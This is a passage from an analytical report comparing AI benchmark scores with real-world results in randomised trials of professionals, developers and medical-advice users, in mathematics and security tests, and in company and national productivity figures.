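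Pass-through on these projects has therefore been rising, the opposite of diminishing returns. The ceiling argument predicts this rise for hard tasks, but it also predicts that gains will shrink again once success is well above 50%. Changes in budgets and scaffolds could also explain part of the rise.

The gap between benchmark scores and results on paid work is still large. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro in June 2026, and a month later it produced acceptable work on 15.8% of the freelance projects. Repairing code and making animations are different skills, so the gap of about 64 points isn't a clean measure of how much SWE-bench Pro overstates ability. But anyone who took the coding score as a sign of readiness for remote work in general would have expected far too much. The 15.8% wasn't a lasting limit, since Fable 5.2 completed more than two and a half times as many projects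 within four months.

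## Randomised trials of people using AI

A test on freelance work shows what an agent can produce without help. Most people instead ask AI for help with part of a job, correct or ignore the answer, and stay responsible for the result. How much they gain depends on the model, what they tell it and what they do with its answers.

A randomised trial measures this gain by choosing at random who gets the AI system, or which tasks people may use it for. With enough people, the groups will be about equally skilled and motivated, so a difference in their results should come from the system. Usage records lack this safeguard because the keenest or most skilled workers may be more likely to use AI.

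Most trials compare people who have an AI system with people who don't. This shows whether that system helps, but not whether a better one would help more. To test that, researchers have to give different people different models. They can then calculate the pass-through by comparing the gain in people's results with the gain in the models' own scores.

### Professionals with 13 different models

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and gave each either one of 13 models or no AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. In one, a manager had to correct a junior analyst's report on whether a textile company should expand to Greece. Experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7. Each acceptable piece of work earned $15, or $30 if its grade was 5 or more.

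Having any of the models raised the average grade by about 0.6 points. Merali also reports that people with AI earned 81% more per minute, before bonuses. That figure is too high, because Merali divides the gain by a regression constant of $0.69 instead of the control group's average of $0.98. The AI users averaged about $1.47, which is 50% more. Even 50% suggests a larger time saving than the trial found. The average task took only about 100 seconds less with AI, out of nearly 27 minutes, and chance could explain the difference. A few people who finish very quickly can greatly raise average earnings per minute while barely changing the average time.

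The study's main result is that each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%. But the calculation treats people without AI as if they had used a model released in November 2022. The trend therefore mixes the benefit of newer models with the benefit of having any model, and it would show task times falling even if all 13 models were equally useful.

Merali's estimate for compute avoids this problem because it includes only the people who had AI. Ten times as much training compute was associated with about 6% less time, but the 95% interval runs from 16% less to 6% more. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly time saving to compute and the rest to better methods. This split deserves little weight because it combines the uncertain compute estimate with the flawed yearly one. The finding that newer models saved more time on analysis than on tasks that required other software also deserves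 little weight. Once Merali adjusted for the participants' backgrounds, the yearly saving was roughly 10% for both.

The results for quality are more informative. Merali also had graders mark the models' own answers to the analytical tasks, which allows a comparison of people alone, models alone and people using models.

| Who did the work | Average grade (0–7) |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
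| Weakest models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People with the weakest models | about 4.3 |
| Best models alone | 5.0 to 6.0 |
| People with the best models | about 4.3 |

Each tenfold increase in compute raised the grade of the models' own work by 0.51 points, but the grade of work by people using the models changed by −0.03 points, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.27. The best estimate of the share of the models' gain that carried over to users' work is therefore about zero, and even the top of the interval implies only about half (0.27 ÷ 0.51).

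People with the strongest models would have scored higher if they had handed in the model's answer unchanged. Merali suggests that they stopped once their work met a fixed standard. But the bonus began at grade 5, above their average grade, so they had a reason to aim higher. They may instead not have recognised that the model's draft was better than their own version.

A company could avoid this loss by letting the model do such tasks alone, but whether that is wise depends on the job. These tasks were self-contained and took less than an hour, and the models Epoch tested on its own staff's work still made serious mistakes that a person had to catch.

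Merali also estimates that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade. Merali bases this on the 81% gain and assumes that the 8% yearly saving will continue. Using the 50% gain instead would lower the estimate to 14–15%, and the yearly saving is also doubtful.

### Larger models and political persuasion

Diminishing returns are clearer in political persuasion. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten US political issues, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, and the researchers assumed that the two largest, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, had at least 300 billion. In spring 2024, 25,982 American adults each gave their opinion on one of the issues. Most first read a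 message from one of the models, some read one written by a person, and a control group read nothing.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. Persuasiveness rose by about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in model size. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not detectably more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model was detectably more persuasive than the human writers.

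The researchers then tried other curves, and the one that fitted best flattens even on a logarithmic scale. It predicts that, compared with a model with 300 billion parameters, one with 3 trillion would be less than 1 point more persuasive and one with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive. The simple logarithmic rule predicts gains of 2.9 and 5.8 points. The flatter curve is only slightly better supported, however. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result, the average error was 1.40 with the flatter curve and 1.47 with the logarithmic rule.

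Hackenburg and colleagues also examined why larger models did better. They checked whether each message was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the intended side. Messages from larger models met these criteria more often, and the advantage of size shrank after adjusting for this. The largest models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve further on these criteria. These qualities plausibly explain the advantage of size, but the study does not prove this, because the researchers did not assign them to messages at random.

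The format, a single message of about 200 words, may also have limited how persuasive the models could be. In a follow-up, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), 76,977 British adults each argued with one of 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a message it had written, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52%. Persuasion in conversation rose by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute.

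The training a model received after it had learned to predict text could matter more than compute. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the 3.2 points that the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. A small model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9 when the researchers used a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. So better methods can keep bringing gains, as they have on benchmarks, even while returns to size diminish.

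Both experiments show how persuasion responds to effort, but neither measures pass-through, because neither compares persuasion with a benchmark score. More persuasion isn't always valuable. In the follow-up, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

### People asking for medical advice

In medicine, models had very high test scores before anyone checked how much their advice helped the public. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults short descriptions of everyday medical problems, drawn from ten scenarios. Each person had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

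The researchers randomly assigned participants either to a group that could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and had GPT-4o play the patient in simulated conversations.

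| Who answered | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right course of action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| People using the models | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |

People using a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. For example, if a third of the AI users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

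When real people described the problem, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when the models were given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the person supplied more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

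Roughly half of the remaining successes were lost between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were right. People then listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were right, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. The scoring exaggerates this loss somewhat, because an answer counted as right if any listed condition was relevant, which favoured the models' longer lists.

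Using a better model did not detectably help people. On their own, GPT-4o chose the right course of action 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 did so 48.8% of the time, but people using either model did about as well as the control group.

Scores on exam questions did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in the matching scenario. Simulated patients seemed more realistic but predicted real users' results little better. Their success at naming conditions in a given scenario had no visible relationship with real people's success, and the relationship for choices of action was weak. Their results also varied too little, since in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario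 they chose the right action either every time or never.

With only ten scenarios, these comparisons could miss a moderate relationship. The participants also weren't ill, and someone with real symptoms might describe them better or panic. A company could avoid the problem in Merali's experiment by letting a model write the report alone, but a patient has to stay involved because nobody else knows the symptoms. Doctors ask patients about their symptoms, whereas a licensing exam provides that information in advance.

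People using a model sometimes do as well as the model alone, or better. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on written biology tests from about 5% to over 17%, and often brought them close to the models' own scores or beyond. Practical work was harder to improve. In the physical laboratory trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), AI helped beginners grow cells with fewer attempts and in less time. Participants who used the models more did no better, but this is weak evidence, since people who are struggling may ask for more help. The researchers suspect that benchmarks miss some of the difficulties of laboratory work.

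### Experienced programmers in their own projects

Earlier trials had found that AI made programmers much faster. In one, programmers using AI built a very simple web server in 56% less time than those without it. METR wanted to know whether this held for experienced programmers doing their normal work.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss for each task then determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

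The measure was

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without) − 1.

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The unadjusted difference was 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be somewhat harder, and the researchers used the developers' predictions to correct for this.

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to save 24% of their time. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of 39% and 38%. The developers' predictions tracked which tasks would take longest, so their error was specific to AI's effect rather than a sign of a poor sense of time in general.

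Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less time writing code and looking for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They also had knowledge of their projects that the model lacked. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew well, and thought it quite possible that AI would help people with small new projects or unfamiliar code.

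Inexperience with the tools is another possible cause. Willison, a programmer, pointed out in a blog post that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor, and that the one developer with more than 50 hours of practice got faster. He suspected that the trial had mainly measured how much learning a new tool slows people down. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that earlier trials had found speedups among people with no more experience. One developer's speedup is also weak evidence for a learning curve, especially since the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

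Rush also raised the possibility that developers who rely on AI for years become worse at working without it. A later trial would then show a larger benefit from AI even if the AI had not improved.

### A repeat with missing tasks

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

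| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear speedup by itself. But the change between the trials is larger than chance would usually produce. If the first trial's figure also holds for the ten who returned, the ratio of their time with AI to their time without it fell by about 31%, from 1.19 to 0.82, with a rough interval of 5% to 50% for the fall. Part of the fall may come from practice or from better tools around the models.

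METR nevertheless considers the second trial unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they might have had to do them without AI, depending on a coin toss. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

This makes the estimated speedup too small. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven and 80% on the other three. If the developer submits only the seven, the measured saving will be 10%, although the true average is 31%. Losing the developers who gain most from AI has the same effect. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

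Other problems don't all bias the result in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest ones, the work without AI looks faster than it was, and the benefit of AI again looks too small. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long either job had taken. Others said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, which a comparison of times doesn't measure.

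In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. The speedup was 6% across all the available data, 12% for tasks on which the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The developer who gained most was about 25% faster. Assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data, TFD estimated a speedup of 20%. The true figure could be higher, because AI may have sped up the missing tasks more than any that developers submitted.

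METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed up developers materially. The evidence supports a change in that direction since early 2025 but gives little indication of its size. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or tasks that the researchers choose. Another option is to have each developer use AI for all tasks or none, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks but might make even more of them unwilling to take part.

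### Trials from the second half of 2026

Later trials have looked more closely at who benefits and what happens after the task is finished. *(Im)Paired Programming* by Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (July 2026) reported a trial in which 54 computer science students had to program a variant of noughts and crosses. Unusually, every student had AI. One group had an agent that edited the code directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

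The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then did much worse than the other group on questions about their own code. When they added features without the agent, they did only slightly better, even though they started from better code. If the trial had ended after the first task, it would have measured only the gains in speed and requirements met.

Balepur and colleagues also found that the agent group did worse at adding features than chatbot users whose first version was equally accurate. This comparison is less reliable, because a student who wrote an accurate program with little help was probably more skilled than one who wrote an equally accurate one with an agent. The chatbot was also deliberately limited, and GPT-4.1 was well behind the leading models by the time the results came out.

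*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (August 2026) reported that access to an AI assistant made people faster and much more likely to find the root cause of a problem. People with less education gained more and nearly caught up with the others on that part of the task, though they did not fully catch up overall. Trials of the same model can therefore find different average benefits depending on who takes part, such as experts or beginners.

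Researchers also measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for all settings. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) notes that results vary widely with the setting, tool and trial design. It is therefore risky to treat differences between trials from different years as progress. METR's pair of trials is more useful than most because the same organisation asked nearly the same question twice.

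### Models that change before the results arrive

Recruiting people, running a trial and getting it through peer review take time. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, but their article didn't appear until February 2026.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies that tested AI models, not all of them trials. The median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days when the study appeared, or 395 days for journal articles. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, METR's time horizon grows about sixfold in 281 days and twelvefold in 395. Only three studies had clearly rerun any of their tests on a newer model. Iacono chose the 40 by hand for variety, so the figures may not hold for research in general.

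Some trial results go out of date faster than others. The 95% score that models achieved on their own in the medical trial applies to three particular models from 2024. The finding that people leave out important symptoms could hold for longer, because it is partly about how people behave. But a newer model might ask about the missing symptoms, and only another trial with real users can show whether that solves the problem.

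Trials also tend to miss the largest changes in how people work. A person with several AI agents may start projects that nobody would have attempted before, and comparing the time per task leaves these projects out. Merali's tasks took less than about an hour, and METR asked developers to split up anything longer than two hours, so neither trial could show what happens when somebody gives an AI a week of work.

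A trial that includes several generations of models, as Merali's did, stays useful for longer, because the trend from older to newer models is still informative after all of them are obsolete. But such a trial needs many participants. Merali would have needed about 2,400 participants with AI to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6% time saving per tenfold increase in compute, and the estimate is based on 316.

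## Results in use: solved problems, company surveys and productivity figures

Records of what people have achieved with AI are more current than most trials, but they come from uncontrolled conditions. They range from solved mathematical problems, where success is clear, to national productivity figures, where AI's contribution is hard to detect.

### Mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that real results can keep pace with scores. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that Epoch AI assembled with expert mathematicians. Problems in Tier 4, its hardest level, can take a specialist days or weeks. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the one problem no earlier model had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI gives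 the model's score as 97.6%.

The early and late scores come from different versions of the test. On the old version, GPT-5 Pro reached 13% (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38% (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). If all 19 were among the 48 problems Epoch used for scoring, and no model could get credit for them, GPT-5.4 Pro would have solved 18 of the 29 sound problems, or 62%, and the launch score would have been about 8%. These changes may therefore explain part of the later rise, but not most of the rise since launch.

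Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation too. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had the solutions to 28 of those 48 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of these and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had withheld. With so few problems the difference could be luck, but a leak would be expected to raise the score on the problems OpenAI had solutions to.

During the same period, AI systems began solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time, which had been an open question for about 90 years. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

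On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s that computer scientists regard as a warm-up for the famous P ≠ NP problem. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of n rows and n columns. The permanent has the same formula as the better-known determinant, except that every term has a plus sign. The determinant takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that Anthropic's proof puts the number for the permanent at no less than about

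exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3)),

where c is a positive constant. The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so no fixed power is enough. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is a slightly weaker result.

Tier 4 scores could hardly have reflected any of this later progress. GPT-6 Astra had solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the new version, so a stronger model could solve only one more. Scores and real results rose together until the scores were close to the maximum, and real results kept improving after that.

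### Failures, costs and human help

A list of famous successes doesn't show how often AI systems fail. The mathematician Terence Tao made this point in a 2026 lecture quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom): "Successes are announced and failures are not." When OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in August, it put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news of how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (Mowshowitz) reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown confirmed failures on other major problems, including the Millennium Prize problems. The proof for one of those, Navier–Stokes, followed less than six weeks later.

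Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list of problems in advance so that they could measure a success rate. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions, chose 68 conjectures still open in August 2026 that he considered the most interesting and difficult. A human-written solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, without human help, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean within 72 hours and a $300 budget.

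| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 (%) | Open Erdős conjectures resolved (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 | 0 |

For every model in the table, the Tier 4 score was more than 80 percentage points higher than the model's success rate on important open problems. Repeated attempts suggest that the difference between two successes and none was not due to luck. GPT-6 Astra resolved one of its two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four.

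Further successes cost much more. The main run solved two conjectures for roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 each. Epoch then made many more attempts with larger budgets, which brought the total cost to over $220,000 and the number of conjectures resolved to five. The three new solutions therefore cost about $67,000 each. This figure is too high, because some of the extra money went on solving the first two conjectures again, but spending more on this one model clearly brought diminishing returns.

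Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). By 29 October, Epoch AI's page on *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved. Those 17 include problems solved by people, but many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. A benchmark of open problems can therefore go from nearly impossible to a quarter solved in two months. Without the cost of the failed attempts, it is unclear how much of that change came from better models and how much from more spending.

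OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes proof, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent.

It is also hard to tell how much people contributed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) noted that the result was controversial. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but it is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone if the central idea came from people.

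In October, First Proof (2026), a non-profit project, gave five AI systems 24 hours to solve ten problems from current research without human help. The problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a scaffold that calls the same model many times, solved nine for $1,888, about 50 times as much. In the previous round, an earlier OpenAI model had solved five problems for $117 and ProofCouncil seven for $3,200. Costs fell and success rose between the rounds, though each round used new problems.

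### When the test is the task

Scores and results are probably so closely linked in mathematics because a proof checker can verify whether an answer is right, while no such check exists for a freelance animation. If Lean accepts a proof of an open conjecture, the conjecture is solved, and no client or maintainer has to agree.

Software with an exact specification has a similar advantage. In MirrorCode, the benchmark Epoch built with METR, an agent has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and can compare its version's output with the original's any number of times. Adamczewski says on Epoch AI's podcast that agents can work on such tasks for a very long time because they can check their progress. They had already rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines, a job he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks.

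Even in mathematics, the test differs somewhat from the task. Tier 4 accepts a bare answer, such as a number, whereas research requires a proof. Requiring a proof in Lean can make a test harder than the task. When an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. GPT-6 Astra may have failed some of its 66 unsolved conjectures in the main run because it couldn't put a proof into Lean.

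A mathematician also has to explain a proof, credit earlier work and find problems worth solving. First Proof's reviewers judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited the literature adequately. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct. Similarly, METR's maintainers often found that working software patches were too poorly written to merge. Adamczewski and Bloom add that finding the right question is often harder than answering it, and a benchmark of existing problems cannot test that skill.

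Success in computer security can also be judged by the outcome, because an intruder either gains control of a network or doesn't. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result doesn't mean that they would always defeat a well-guarded company.

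GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was larger on recent software weaknesses than on older ones. On ExploitBench, which uses known weaknesses, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, a gain of 21.5 points. Because the models might have learned about these weaknesses in training, OpenAI also built a version from weaknesses of the previous three months. The scores on that version were 5.5% and 39%, a gain of 33.5 points. The older test therefore greatly overstated both models' ability to handle new cases, but it did not overstate the improvement between them. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models.

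### Company surveys and national figures

Mathematics and security are a tiny part of the economy. Broader figures cover far more work, but each reflects only certain kinds of change.

| Measure | Latest figure | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses using AI | About 25% (reported December 2026) | Whether a firm uses AI at all |
| Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37%, unchanged (August 2026) | Whether managers see an effect, however small |
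| US output per hour worked, nonfarm businesses | Up 2.1% in a year (third quarter of 2026) | The combined effect of everything that changes productivity |

The first figure, the share of firms using AI, comes from Census Bureau surveys reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is rising gradually and is over 60% among computing and publishing firms. A firm where one employee tries a chatbot counts the same as one that has handed its customer service to AI agents, so the measure can miss a large increase in use within firms that had already adopted AI.

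McKinsey's figure, from *The state of AI in 2026*, has a similar weakness. If AI added 1% to a company's profit last year and adds 10% this year, the company is among the 37% both times. The flat share shows that the benefits haven't spread to more companies, which is evidence against the idea that every improvement in the models quickly brings a profit. But it doesn't show whether the benefits have grown at companies that already had them. Managers may also find it hard to separate AI's effect from that of prices, sales or other new software.

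AI users' own estimates of their productivity gains are no more reliable. In the podcast, Adamczewski guessed that AI doubles the speed of his work on benchmarks, but pointed out that METR's research had shown people to be bad at such estimates. A survey of self-reported gains can show that people like the tools and which tasks they use them for, but its percentages don't measure time saved.

The productivity figure, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, doesn't rely on self-reports and covers most of the economy. Growth was 2.1%, at the low end of its range over the past two years, so the figure shows no AI boom. But a moderate gain from AI wouldn't be visible in it. If a fifth of all workers saved 10% of their time with AI and used that time to produce more, output per hour would rise by about 2% in total. Spread over four years, that is half a percentage point a year, which ordinary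 swings in the economy can easily hide.

### Why better models may barely change the totals

One explanation is that benchmarks leave out the hard parts of jobs. *The real reason AI benchmarks haven’t reflected economic impacts*, an Epoch AI essay, suggests that this was partly deliberate. Researchers working on language models in 2016 didn't expect them to do economically useful work soon, so they designed cheap, simple tests. Hong and colleagues add that designers often base a benchmark's difficulty on what earlier models could do rather than on what a job requires. Benchmarks also leave out many work activities. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports that a group of agent benchmarks together covered 56.5% of these activities, and even the broadest, GDPval, covered less than half.

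If this explanation is right, models should fail at complete jobs even when a willing employer gives them good tools and clear instructions. They did fail when Epoch tested them on its own work. The benefits should also come in jumps, because an employer can hand over a task only when the model can do almost all of it.

Leaving out the hard parts need not make real progress slower than progress on tests. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) proposes that models pay a "messiness tax" when they move from benchmarks to the real world, and that this tax may be a fixed fraction:

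real time horizon = c × time horizon on tests, with c below 1.

With c = 0.1, a model that can finish 40-hour tasks on a test can finish only four-hour tasks at work. But if both horizons double every 3.6 months, the horizon at work reaches 40 hours after log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 more doublings, or about a year. The tenfold gap therefore delays progress at work by about a year without slowing its rate.

METR's study of project maintainers gives some reason to doubt that the fraction is fixed. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the time horizon based on maintainers' judgments was half the one based on tests. For the four later models, it was between a twentieth and a fifth of the test-based horizon. These estimates are very rough, and the rise in completed freelance projects since then suggests that the gap may have narrowed again in other kinds of work.

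Another explanation is slow adoption. A company has to choose a system, connect it to its data, settle who is responsible for mistakes and retrain its staff, and it may have to redesign the work before it sees much benefit. If this explanation is right, gains should be largest in firms and industries that adopted AI early and reorganised around it, and productivity should keep rising for years even if no better model appears. Only a quarter of businesses have adopted AI, so there is plenty of room for such growth. The explanation would be hard to defend if companies that had used AI heavily for several years still showed no gains.

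Bottlenecks could limit the benefit even in those companies. If AI can do a share s of a job and makes that part k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k).

Suppose AI can do 30% of a job. Making that part twice as fast raises output per hour by 18%, and making it ten times as fast raises output by 37%. Even if AI did it instantly, the gain would be 43%, because the other 70% would take as long as before. Further speedups therefore add less and less output, although nothing is wrong with the model or the test. If a better model could instead do 90% of the job ten times as fast, output per hour would rise more than fivefold.

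Epoch's benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems is a small example. Greg Burnham, Epoch's head of benchmarking, says AI helps moderately with writing the programs that check solutions. The main limits are thinking of suitable problems, which models aren't good at, and his own time, because he reviews every problem. Faster programming does little about either. If steps like these limit output, AI should bring large time savings on single steps, small changes in total output and a growing pile of work waiting for review. A company that removes the last manual step should then see a sudden improvement.

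Official statistics may also be slow to record gains. Statisticians revise the figures as better data come in, and some benefits hardly enter them at all. The proof of VP ≠ VNP adds almost nothing to measured output, and a lawyer who charges the same fee for a better contract may appear no more productive. If mismeasurement is the main reason for the weak figures, later revisions should tend to be upward, and companies' internal records should show gains before the national totals do. Mismeasurement can't easily explain McKinsey's flat 37%, since managers can notice a change in their own profits without national statistics.

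These explanations can all be true at once, and under any of them the totals could stay flat while models improved quickly. Suppose freelance projects like those in the Remote Labor Index make up 1% of all work, and a fifth of clients are willing to use AI. If the share of projects that AI can complete rises from 5% to 40%, the extra automated work is 0.35 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.07% of the total. That increase would not show up in national statistics, even though AI could complete eight times as many projects.

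The totals would also be weak if models had stopped getting better at real work, so they can't show whether models are still improving. If progress had stopped, new models should do no better than old ones on the same jobs. But the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index has risen steeply, partly because of larger budgets and better tools.

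## How to judge a claim about what a system can do

A developer might cite a high benchmark score to show that its model beats a rival's, that models are improving quickly, that the model can do most of a programmer's job, or that it will save a company money. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that suffices | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is better than model B at this kind of task | Both models tested on the same sound tasks, with comparable setups and costs, and a lead too large to be luck | Scores from each developer's own setup, or a one-point lead |
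| Models are improving this fast | Several generations tested alike, on tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for them | One high score, or scores from different versions of a test |
| The model can do this share of a job | Whole pieces of work, chosen to represent the job, that a client or employer would accept | The share of test questions passed or requirements met |
| The model is worth this much | Costs and results with and without the model, including checking and failed attempts | Wages multiplied by a test score, or users' own estimates |

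The easiest claim to support is that one model is better than another, since Moritz Hardt argues that rankings tend to be more reliable than scores. But a model that leads on one set of questions may not lead on similar ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, therefore separates *benchmark accuracy*, which covers only the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which covers the wider population of similar questions.

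Suppose models A and B take a 200-question test, and each gives the same answers every time it is run. Both models get 140 questions right, A alone gets another 20, and B alone gets another 12. A's lead of 4 percentage points on those questions is certain. On new questions of the same kind, the 95% interval for its lead runs from about −1.5 to 9.5 points, so B could be the better model.

### How researchers check a benchmark's validity

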